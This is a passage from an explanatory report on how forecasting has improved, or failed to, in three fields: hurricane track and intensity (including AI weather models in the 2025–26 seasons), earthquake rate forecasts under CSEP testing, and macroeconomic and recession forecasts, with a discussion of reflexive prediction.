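Much of this work received support from the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Center's parent agency, set it up after the destructive hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, and Congress first funded it in 2009. Gopalakrishnan, Upadhayay and colleagues (2021), in *2020 HFIP R&D Activities Summary*, list its original targets:

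- Reduce average track and intensity errors by 20% in five years and 50% in ten, for forecasts one to five days ahead.
- Detect 90% of rapid intensity changes one day ahead and 60% five days ahead, with false alarms making up no more than 10% and 30% of such forecasts.
- Make seven-day forecasts as accurate as five-day forecasts were in 2003.

Models met the 20% target for both track and intensity, according to NOAA's report to Congress, *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program*. But progress levelled off after 2015, and the project missed its ten-year targets. Errors in the Center's own intensity forecasts were 18% lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s at 48 hours, and 28% lower at five days. These decades don't match the project's dates exactly, but both reductions are far short of the 50% target.

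After Congress wrote the project into law in 2017, NOAA set new targets, including another 50% cut in errors, this time from the 2015–17 average. By 2018–20, errors in cases of rapid intensification had fallen by 27% for one-day forecasts and 19% for two-day forecasts. *A Summary of Recent Achievements and Future Strategic Planning* reports that HWRF's successor, HAFS, meets the new five-year targets and is on course for the ten-year ones. That result comes from re-forecasts of past seasons, so it is weaker evidence than a record of live forecasts.

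The timing of the improvement suggests that the project contributed to it. According to *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program Five-Year Plan* (Marks, Kurkowski and colleagues, 2018), intensity errors were falling by less than 1% a year before the project began. Between the 2000s and the 2010s, the 48-hour intensity error fell by about 2% a year. The project also focused on HWRF, which went from one of the weakest intensity models to the strongest.

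However, HWRF and LGEM were in use before the project's first funding arrived, and computers and global models would have improved anyway. Many of the people who have assessed the project also worked on it.

Some of the fall in error was also luck. The 2015 article from the Center noted that wind shear and dry air had recently kept many Atlantic storms weak, and weak storms tend to produce small errors. Average skill rose from 15.7% to 23.9%, which means the official error fell from about 84% of the baseline's error to 76%, a relative drop of 10%. The official error itself fell by 14–28%, depending on the horizon, so easier storms may explain roughly half of the fall.

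The article added that only an active season would show how much of the progress was real. The 2020 season had a record 30 named storms, yet the average 48-hour intensity error for 2020–24 was 10.0 knots, lower than in the 2010s, and average skill was about 35%. Most of the improvement was evidently real, which shows that forecasts can start improving again after stalling. The project probably deserves much of the credit for intensity, but its credit for track is harder to defend because track errors had been falling for decades before it began.

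The project was also cheap. Skeptical Science puts its total cost at about $250 million for 2009–2019 and cites an estimate that better forecasts save an average of $2 billion per hurricane. If that estimate is roughly right, the project paid for itself even if it caused only a small part of the improvement.

### Rapid intensification and the 2025 season

Forecasters still struggle to predict rapid intensification, in which a storm's highest winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Statistical models rarely predict it, and for years the physics-based models were too coarse to. Without reliable guidance, the Center seldom forecast it either. In 2001 the Center began using an index that estimates the probability of rapid intensification. Since then, official forecasts have predicted a growing share of increases of 20 knots or more, with no clear trend in false alarms.

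Three of the five hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season reached Category 5, the highest level, and episodes of rapid intensification made up about 10% of all forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report an average 48-hour intensity error of 13.7 knots for that season, well above the official goal of 10. Five days ahead, the error was 20.4 knots, almost as large as in the 2000s, and the forecasts were too low by an average of 8.8 knots. But skill stayed close to its record high, because the storms were unusually hard to forecast. The 48-hour track error exceeded its goal of 52 nautical miles by only 1.4.

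In 2023–25, official Atlantic forecasts detected more cases of rapid intensification than any model the Center compared them with. They also had the best critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the number of times it was forecast, observed or both.

### AI hurricane models

2025 was also the first season in which the Center used AI models in its operations. Google DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, did best. The Center compared the average of its ensemble with the official forecasts on identical cases, leaving out the first few storms of the season because the model was not yet available:

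| 2025 average error | Official | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 48 hours (nautical miles) | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| Atlantic track, 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 48 hours | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 120 hours | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic intensity, 48 hours (knots) | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Atlantic intensity, 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, 48 hours | 10.3 | 11.5 |
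| Eastern Pacific intensity, 120 hours | 14.2 | 16.7 |

The model's track forecasts were clearly better at most horizons. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate at every horizon in the eastern Pacific. Its 48-hour Atlantic intensity error was still about 3 knots lower than that of HAFS, the physics-based model designed for this task. The Center's forecasters could consult the AI model before issuing their own forecasts, so the two sets of forecasts are not fully independent.

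Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model can give an extra day of warning. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився передбачати траєкторію ураганів на добу раніше* (2026) reports that in tests on storms from 2023–2025, its five-day track error averaged about 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its lead over the Hurricane Center was much smaller, with a five-day track error about 6% below the official one across both of the Center's ocean basins in 2025.

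Other AI models did well on track but not on intensity. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025 but essentially no intensity skill, because it tended to make storms too weak, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind avoided this problem by also training its model on recorded intensities from an archive of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. The Center had long used records of this kind to check its forecasts.

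This success also complicates the earlier explanation of what intensity forecasts need. Physics-based models improved when they began to represent the storm's core in detail, but Google DeepMind's model achieved similar accuracy without such a fine grid. It still needs a good estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which it takes from ECMWF's analysis. In 2025 its ensemble was the best at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but it performed poorly at shorter lead times.

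In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction for AIFS that cut the intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it does not yet apply to the ensemble that forecasters prefer (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). In the article's preliminary results for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and was again about level with the official intensity forecasts. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their known biases.

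Part of the gap in track accuracy may be deliberate. Forecasters avoid large changes from one forecast to the next because officials need a stable basis for decisions such as evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, the AI model had the lower average error, but its forecasts shifted much more than the official ones.

The model was still ahead on track in mid-October, as Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. Three days before Hurricane Isaias made landfall in Florida, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the American and European physics-based ensembles predicted it at least a day too late. But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had ten hurricanes (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane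 Season Is Over*), so its season is a much better test of the model.

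## Earthquake forecasting: rigorous testing with little gain for large events

Hurricane intensity forecasts stalled for three decades, then improved once models and measurements could capture a storm's core. Forecasts of large earthquakes have not improved in the same way, although seismologists test their models unusually strictly. The progress so far has mostly been in next-day forecasts of small and moderate earthquakes, many of them aftershocks.

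### Predictions and rate forecasts

Seismologists distinguish a prediction, which specifies one particular earthquake, from a forecast, which gives the expected number of earthquakes above some magnitude in an area over a period. If that number is n and the earthquakes occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which is approximately n when n is small.

Rate forecasts rely on the Gutenberg–Richter law, an empirical rule that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. If seismologists expect ten earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in a region next week, the rule implies 0.01 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, a chance of about 1%. Seismologists can issue perfectly calibrated forecasts of this kind without ever warning a city that a large earthquake is coming.

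### The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability

Systematic testing grew out of a Californian working group, Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM). Its members turned their hypotheses into five-year forecasts, agreed on how to evaluate them and outlined a "testing center" for the evaluations, as Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues (2010) recount in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) then built such centres. Since 2007 it has run them in California, Japan, Italy, New Zealand and China to test more than 440 models, according to Bayona (2024).

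*Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules for CSEP's tests. Before a test begins, CSEP fixes the region, the forecast format and the official source of earthquake data. Modellers submit either a finished set of numbers or a program, which the testing centre runs automatically. Each forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes in each narrow magnitude range for every small cell of a map.

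The centre then checks whether the number, locations and magnitudes of the observed earthquakes are plausible under each model. The standard checks assume that earthquakes are independent, but aftershocks are not, so the checks can reject a sound model. Taroni and colleagues allowed for this by rejecting a model only when the observations had a probability below 1% under it, instead of the usual 5%.

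Because the forecasts predate the earthquakes, CSEP can also introduce new scores years later without letting anyone fit a model to the outcomes. Nothing in this design is specific to earthquakes, so other fields, including AI, could copy it.

### The ETAS model

The model to beat in most of these tests is ETAS, short for Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence, which treats earthquakes as if they were contagious. The expected rate at time t and place x is

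rate(t, x) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ, rᵢ, mᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate. The sum runs over every past earthquake i, which occurred at time tᵢ, at a distance rᵢ from x, with magnitude mᵢ. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, use this form for the contribution of an earthquake of magnitude m, at a distance r, after a time t:

g(t, r, m) = k × e^(a(m − M)) × e^(−t/τ) / [(t + c)^(1+ω) × (r² + d × e^(γ(m − M)))^(1+ρ)]

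M is the smallest magnitude the model includes. Seismologists estimate the other constants from past earthquakes. The term with a makes larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. In the denominator, the first bracket makes this triggering fade with time, and the second makes it fade with distance but reach farther for larger earthquakes. The term with τ cuts the triggering off in the long run.

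*Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence with a Neural Point Process* (2023), by the same researchers, simulates earthquakes using realistic constants. With these constants, an earthquake one magnitude larger directly triggers about nine times as many others, and each earthquake triggers others at about a ninth of the rate after ten days as after one day.

Agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland use ETAS for aftershock forecasts. Most versions draw the magnitude of each new earthquake at random from the Gutenberg–Richter law, regardless of earlier earthquakes. These versions can therefore show that earthquakes of all sizes have become more likely this week, but not that the next one will be unusually large.

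### Information gain per earthquake

Seismologists usually compare two models by their information gain per earthquake:

gain = (1/N) × Σ ln(new rate / old rate) − (new total − old total) / N

N is the number of earthquakes that occurred. The sum compares the two models' rates at the times and places of those earthquakes, and the totals are the numbers of earthquakes each model expected. The second term keeps a model from scoring higher just by forecasting more earthquakes everywhere. If the old model expects the right total, N, and a rival multiplies every rate by ten, the rival gains ln 10, or about 2.3, from the first term but loses 9 from the second.

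If both models expect the same total number of earthquakes, a gain of 2 means that the new model gave the observed earthquakes about 7.4 (e²) times the probability density, as a geometric average. The best next-day models for California reach roughly this level. In *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, Bayona, Herrmann and colleagues report preliminary results for 11 models, with gains of about 2.0 over a benchmark whose rates never change. They measured the gain per map cell that had an earthquake, so that a dense cluster would count less.

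This gain is statistically large but modest in practice. If the benchmark probability of an earthquake in a cell today is one in 10,000, a gain of 2 raises it to about seven in 10,000.

### Prospective tests in California

The RELM experiment tested 17 forecasts from 2006 to 2010, during which 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred. Some forecasts used the slow deformation of the crust, and others used the slip rates of faults. The best forecast, known as HKJ, instead used a smoothed map of where earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more had occurred since 1981, as Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013) report in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*.

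Researchers then tried to improve on HKJ by multiplying its rates by a function of another model's rates. Several of these hybrids did significantly better than HKJ on the 2006–2010 earthquakes, the same ones used to fit them. One that added crustal deformation in southern California gained more than 0.5 per earthquake, or about 1.6 times the probability density.

*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested 16 hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly more informative than HKJ. Bayona and colleagues attribute this to an unstable fit between the component models, though 40 earthquakes might be too few to reveal a small advantage. In weather forecasting, by contrast, gains measured on past cases have largely carried over to new ones.

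The next-day test had far more data. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* evaluates 27 models that CSEP ran between August 2007 and August 2018. The models produced over 50,000 daily forecasts. During that period, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with the locations and 95% with the magnitudes.

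A model can pass the magnitude test by assuming the Gutenberg–Richter law, so the high figure for magnitudes is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The low figure for earthquake numbers fits the preliminary results, in which most models forecast too many earthquakes in quiet times and too few during active sequences.

The best evidence that earthquake forecasting has improved is that the newer models did better than the older ones. In the same evaluation, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues also credit models calibrated on smaller earthquakes with better performance, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compare otherwise similar models in the *Supplementary material* and describe the gains from adding smaller earthquakes as positive but statistically insignificant.

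There was very little data on larger earthquakes. The supplement splits the comparison for magnitude 4.95 and above into two periods, one with seven earthquakes and the other with six, and the measured gains fluctuate widely with each new earthquake.

Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) made CSEP's next-day forecasts public in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, so researchers can now compare newer models with them. One such model, UCERF3-ETAS, combines ETAS with a long-term model of California's faults. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) found in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* that it beat the older models in most periods but did not beat all of them during swarms, which are clusters of earthquakes without one dominant shock.

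This test was only "pseudo-prospective". The researchers gave the model only data from before each forecast day began, but they ran the test years later, when the outcomes were already known.

### Italy's ten-year test

Italy's experiments began in 2009 and 2010, with separate tests of one-day, three-month and five-year forecasts. Taroni and colleagues counted 97 target earthquakes in the first five years, of which only 14 had a magnitude of 4.95 or more. The one-day models forecast the number and magnitudes of earthquakes acceptably, and one version of ETAS also got the locations right. None of the three-month models passed. They kept their rates constant within each period, so they could not respond to a new sequence of aftershocks.

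Taroni and colleagues also combined the one-day models into ensembles. These were consistent with the number, locations and magnitudes of the earthquakes and did as well as the best single model. This helps when nobody knows in advance which model will be best, but weather forecasters gain more from averaging.

In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues later extended the evaluation of the long-term forecasts to ten years. The best models used fault information and more than a century of earthquake records. The rankings were stable over time, which suggests ten years is long enough to separate good models from bad ones in Italy. Still, no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

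The Italian result differs from California's, where a map of recent small earthquakes beat forecasts based on faults. The best method in one region may therefore not be the best in another.

### Neural networks against ETAS

ETAS has only about ten adjustable constants, while earthquake catalogues now contain hundreds of thousands of events. Machine-learning researchers have therefore tried to replace its formula with neural networks that learn how past earthquakes affect later ones. Several of these models did well on a benchmark of Japanese earthquakes. But that benchmark left out the period around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, let models train on data from after some of the test periods, and included no comparison with a full ETAS model.

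EarthquakeNPP corrects these faults. It uses Californian data from 1971 to 2021 and tests each model on earthquakes that happened after the ones it was trained on. None of the five neural models outperformed ETAS overall. Among the three that could produce a likelihood for each earthquake, timing forecasts were often close to those of ETAS and occasionally slightly better, but location forecasts were always worse.

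For the other two, SMASH and DSTPP, Stockman and colleagues simulated each day 10,000 times and applied CSEP's checks. The table shows the share of days on which each model passed. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days.

| Check | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, all of California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Location, all of California | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Number, southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
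| Location, southern California | 88.3% | 51.1% | 6.1% |

The neural models did worst relative to ETAS during large earthquake sequences, when forecasts matter most. Stockman and colleagues suggest this is because none of the models used the magnitudes of past earthquakes. Some also used only the last 20 events, whereas ETAS sums the contributions of all earlier events. ETAS had trouble forecasting the busiest days too, so there is room for a better model.

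Newer results are more favourable to neural networks. In the 2023 study of central Italy, a neural model had already matched ETAS on the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, and beat it when both could also learn from much smaller ones. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fed the output of ETAS into a neural network. This hybrid forecast timing better than ETAS in all five EarthquakeNPP catalogues they used, but did not consistently forecast magnitudes better than the Gutenberg–Richter law.

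The hybrid ignores locations, and Xiong and colleagues tested it on past earthquakes. California's earlier hybrids also looked good on past earthquakes, although Xiong and colleagues kept their test data separate from their training data.

Small samples are another reason for caution. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Igilik (2026) retested a neural model of weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia that Igilik had proposed earlier. Against a fairer baseline, the model's advantage shrank to 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. That advantage came entirely from one week in one map cell, out of 4,420 such combinations. Without it, the model was 0.7% worse than the baseline.

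Adding one parameter that allows counts to vary more widely is a much simpler change, and it did help. In the test period, six cases had three or more earthquakes in a week. The expected number under a version of ETAS was 0.72 without the parameter and 4.45 with it. Most models with such a parameter also passed a blind test on data from 2024 to September 2026.

### Scores dominated by small earthquakes

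In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer call CSEP "a kind of gold standard" for statistical testing but judge its steps toward better forecasts of large earthquakes to be very small. The ETAS model fits aftershocks well, but in their view most versions of it are scarcely better than a constant rate for the largest events. As far as they know, CSEP has never influenced the fault-based parts of official hazard models, which account for most of the estimated hazard.

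Part of the problem is that information gain counts a magnitude 3 earthquake as much as a magnitude 7. Among 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, the Gutenberg–Richter law implies about one of magnitude 7 or more. Suppose a new model gains 0.1 on each of the other 999 and loses 2 on the large one. Its average gain is (99.9 − 2) / 1,000, or about 0.098, so it scores higher even though it assigned the most destructive earthquake less than a seventh of the probability density that the old model did.

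Schoenberg and Schorlemmer propose a measure, Q, which is the average forecast rate at the largest 5% of earthquakes divided by the average rate over the whole region and period. A model that forecasts the same rate everywhere scores about 1, and higher scores are better.

Q rightly emphasises large earthquakes, but it has a flaw that Brier's squared errors avoid. Because Q averages the forecast rates themselves, a modeller can raise the expected score by concentrating the forecast on the most likely location and neglecting the rest. Information gain calculated only for large earthquakes, which they also suggest, does not reward this. Either measure would depend on very few events, since the largest 5% of California's 40 target earthquakes in 2011–2020 is only two earthquakes.

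Test results also rarely show modellers which part of a model to fix, because CSEP's scores usually apply to the whole model. Weather researchers, by contrast, can often trace a bad forecast to a region or a process. Tests of fault-based forecasts have failed because nobody has found a procedure for assigning earthquakes to fault segments that works without case-by-case human judgement.

Schoenberg and Schorlemmer nevertheless defend CSEP, comparing seismology before prospective testing to medicine before randomised trials. Seismologists kept proposing models that fitted past earthquakes but failed on new ones, much as doctors promoted operations that later proved ineffective. The record supports this defence, since prospective tests removed the apparent advantage of California's hybrid models. Prospective tests in Italy also counted against models that assume large earthquakes are more likely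 where the local ratio of large to small ones is high.

The two authors add that scientific progress is usually slow and that CSEP could recognise a better model if someone proposed one. That is a good reason to keep testing, but researchers still have to develop better models as well as reject bad ones.

### Why large earthquakes remain so hard to forecast

The physical laws that govern faults do not change from decade to decade, and forecasts do not affect faults, so neither instability nor reflexivity can explain the lack of progress. The remaining possible explanations are that large earthquakes are rare, that measurements of stress at depth are lacking, and that large earthquakes may be inherently unpredictable.

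The rarity of large earthquakes slows learning. Of the 40 Californian earthquakes in the 2011–2020 test, five had a magnitude of 6 or more and only one reached 7. At that rate, recording 30 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more would take three centuries. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer therefore recommend testing forecasts worldwide. CSEP's global grid has more than six million cells, too many for so few earthquakes, so they also suggest using larger cells where earthquakes are scarce.

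But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The southern Californian catalogue in EarthquakeNPP gives models more than 12,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more to learn from, yet the hybrid model of Xiong and colleagues forecast magnitudes there no better than the Gutenberg–Richter law. The record of past earthquakes seems to contain useful information about when and where the next ones will occur, but very little about their size.

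Missing observations could explain this. A catalogue lists past earthquakes but doesn't show how close each part of a fault is to breaking. Igilik attributes the excess of busy weeks partly to hidden local conditions, such as the movement of fluids underground. Extra information, such as records of small earthquakes in California and maps of faults in Italy, has also helped in several tests. Weather forecasting in the southern hemisphere had a similar problem before good satellite data, when checking forecasts every day could not make up for missing measurements. However, none of the additions tested so far comes close to measuring stress at depth, so nobody knows how much such measurements would help.

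Some seismologists have argued that earthquakes are inherently unpredictable. For example, whether a small rupture stops or grows into a large one might depend on details too fine for any instrument to measure. Weather researchers can estimate the limit of predictability by running a good model from slightly different starting conditions, but seismologists cannot yet do the same for a real fault because they do not know its starting conditions. Their failures so far could therefore be due to either a lack of data or a fundamental limit.

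The lack of observations looks like the most useful explanation to pursue because it suggests what to measure next. But large earthquakes are rare, so it will take a long time to find out whether any remedy works. How long depends on whether large earthquakes follow the same rules as moderate ones. If they do, seismologists can develop and test models on the many moderate earthquakes and then apply them to large ones. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer warn that meaningful forecasts of large earthquakes might otherwise be centuries away.

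## Economic forecasting: missed recessions and forecasts that change outcomes

Economists can check their forecasts every quarter, and governments have paid for statistics and models for decades. Yet forecasts of growth a year ahead have improved little since the 1970s, after accounting for how calm the economy was. One possible explanation is reflexivity, the effect of a published forecast on its outcome, because households, businesses and governments react to forecasts, unlike the faults that cause earthquakes.

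### The record for growth and inflation

Zarnowitz found no trend in the errors of US forecasts between 1953 and 1984. Heilemann and Stekler (2012), in *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, looked for a trend in the errors of German forecasts for 1967–2010. They compared year-ahead forecasts from the federal government, the Council of Economic Experts, the OECD and a group of research institutes.

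The table shows their results averaged over the four forecasters. Each ratio is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of actual growth or inflation in that period.

| Period | Growth error (points) | Growth ratio | Inflation error (points) | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 1980–89 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 1990–99 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
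| 2000–10 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The standard deviation is the error someone would make if they knew the period's average in advance and forecast it every year. A ratio of 1 means the forecasters did no better than that.

Errors in growth forecasts fell by a third in the 1980s, but the ratio hardly moved, so nearly all of the improvement came from a calmer economy. The ratio improved somewhat in the 1990s and then got worse again. Each period has only ten or eleven forecasts, so small changes in the ratio mean little.

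The error in inflation forecasts stayed at 0.5 points after 2000, while the ratio more than doubled. Inflation had become so steady that forecasts with small errors showed almost no skill. *Has Macroeconomic Forecasting Changed after the Great Recession?* (Döpke, Fritsche and Müller, University of Hamburg, 2019) compared forecasts from 14 German institutions before and after the 2008–09 recession and found only small differences in accuracy.

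The British economy became harder to forecast. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that the root-mean-square error of the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. The Bank's staff worked out what several models would have forecast using only the data available at the time, to separate the effect of volatility from that of skill.

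Over 2015–25, a model that extrapolates from past inflation had one-year-ahead errors about 1.2 times the Bank's, which gives the Bank a skill of roughly 17%. Two and three years ahead, the errors were about equal, so the Bank had no skill against this model. Outside forecasters did about as well as the Bank. These comparisons mainly reflect the inflation surge that began in 2021, because squaring gives large errors the most weight, so they cannot show whether the Bank's skill rose or fell during the decade.

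Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. Its forecast errors kept growing in the same direction, and the researchers show that forecasters can use such a run of errors to correct the forecast trend. They designed this correction after the event, so it still needs to be tested on future forecasts.

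Forecasts have clearly improved at the shortest range. According to *The use of models in producing OECD macroeconomic forecasts*, the OECD's forecasts for the current year have become more accurate, partly because of "nowcasting" models, which use frequently updated indicators to estimate growth in the current and next quarter. Its forecasts for the following year are often little better than naive ones.

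Longer-range forecasts are even less accurate. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts tended to be too high two to five years ahead. In up to half of countries, they were less accurate than assuming that growth would match its recent average. *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts* (Sholomytskyi, 2026) also found this optimism in data for 1999–2023. IMF forecasts also understate how closely growth in other countries follows growth in the United States and China, and this error did not shrink over the period.

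### How late forecasters recognise recessions

Errors averaged over all years understate the errors in recessions, the periods that matter most. Zarnowitz found that in 1971–85 the average error of US forecasts of real growth was 1.2 percentage points for quarters in expansions and 3.0 for quarters in contractions.

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. For each case they looked at the average of private forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics:

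| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.82 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 2.01 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.41 |

Nine months into the recession year, the average forecast still showed growth in 35 of the 153 cases. The IMF's forecasts were almost identical. It predicted 6 of the recessions in the first April and 113 by the last October.

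Forecasters noticed trouble early, lowering their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases between April and October of the year before, but by far too little. They also tended to revise in small steps. Across all years, a one-point revision between October and April was followed by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the next October. If forecasters had used all their information at once, the first revision would not have predicted the second. In recession years, however, An and colleagues found no statistically significant link between successive revisions, so habitual caution may not explain the worst errors.

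Counting missed recessions makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were, because a growth forecast can stay positive even when the forecaster sees a substantial risk of recession. Suppose growth will be 3.5% in a normal year and −3% in a recession. If the chance of recession is 12%, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.88 × 3.5 − 0.12 × 3, or about 2.7%. This forecast stays above zero until the chance of recession passes 54%. A forecaster who saw the risk rise from 12% to 40% would cut the forecast to 0.9% and, if a recession followed, would still count as having missed it.

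Even so, this cannot excuse forecasts that were 5.85 points too high on average. Forecasts made the April before a recession year were about the same as those made for any other year.

Forecasters did better in later recessions, but the apparent improvement could largely reflect a single event, the worldwide slump of 2009. By April of the year before each recession, they had foreseen none of the 70 recessions that came before the 2008–09 crisis and 5 of the 83 that came during or after it. By April of the recession year, they had recognised 25 of the 70 and 59 of the 83. Of those 83, 40 happened in 2009, when the slump was already obvious by April.

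### Two examples of reflexivity

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) repeats a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a low price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money.

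A forecaster who understands the reaction can sometimes allow for it. Suppose a recession has a 60% chance if nobody expects one, but the government spends more as the published probability, q, rises. The true probability then becomes

true probability = 0.6 − 0.5q

If the forecaster ignores the reaction and publishes 60%, the true probability falls to 30%. A correct forecast, q, must equal the probability that results from publishing it, so q = 0.6 − 0.5q, which gives q = 0.4. Publishing 40% prompts enough spending to lower the probability from 60% to 40%.

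Suppose instead that the risk is 50% unless the government acts, and that the government acts only if the published probability is 30% or more, cutting the risk to 5%. No published probability is then correct. A forecast of 30% or more is too high because the risk falls to 5%, and a forecast below 30% is too low because the risk stays at 50%.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only when the forecast doesn't affect the event, so it also fails in this second case. A forecast of 50% prevents most of the recessions it warns about, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as always guessing 50%. A forecast of 30% triggers the same action and has a better expected score of 0.11, even though the forecaster doesn't believe the risk is 30% either with or without action.

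The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts: 50% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts. Both can be correct, but only one condition will come true, so no one can check the other forecast.

Central banks already use conditional forecasts, though usually with a single condition. The Bank of England assumes that its interest rate will follow the path financial markets expect, even if its own policymakers expect something else. After 2021 it raised rates further than markets had expected. This held inflation down, so the Bank's forecasts underestimated inflation by somewhat less than they would have if rates had followed the market path.

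### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. On a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

If the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value, the curve must start on or above the diagonal and end on or below it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. In the first example, the curve falls from 0.6 when the published probability is 0 to 0.1 when it is 1, and meets the diagonal at 0.4.

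The second example breaks the condition that the curve has no jumps. The curve stays at 0.5 until the forecast reaches 0.3, then jumps down to 0.05 without crossing the diagonal. A less predictable government would restore the solution. If it had a 44% chance of acting on a forecast of exactly 30%, the true risk would be 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.05, or about 30%.

Harel argues that jumps are common. Vote shares move in steps of one vote, for example, and retailers charge $39.99 because they expect many buyers to resist a price of $40. Small jumps do little damage, because some forecast will still miss by no more than the largest jump. Jumps are serious when a threshold triggers a large response, as in the pricing example.

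A more practical objection is that the theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. To find it, the forecaster has to know the curve. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that anyone who can make a correct private forecast must already know how people form expectations and act on them. Harel replies that people sometimes respond in ways nobody could have foreseen. For example, a forecast that an asteroid will hit Earth might lead an engineer to invent a defence.

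### Learning from outcomes when people adapt

Forecasters might try to find the correct forecast by trial and error. In the first example, a forecaster who publishes 60% learns that the true probability was 30%, so publishes 30% next time. If the forecaster keeps doing this, the true probability becomes 45%, then 37.5%, then about 41%, halving its distance from 40% each round.

This fails if people react too strongly. Suppose the true probability is 0.88 − 1.2q, or zero if that is negative. The correct forecast is still 40%. But a forecaster who starts at 50% and always publishes the latest true probability will go to 28%, then 54%, then 23%, with the swings widening until the forecasts alternate between 0% and 88%. Frequent verification then moves the forecasts away from 40%.

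Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues generalised this in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. They proved that repeated retraining settles down if

ε < γ / β

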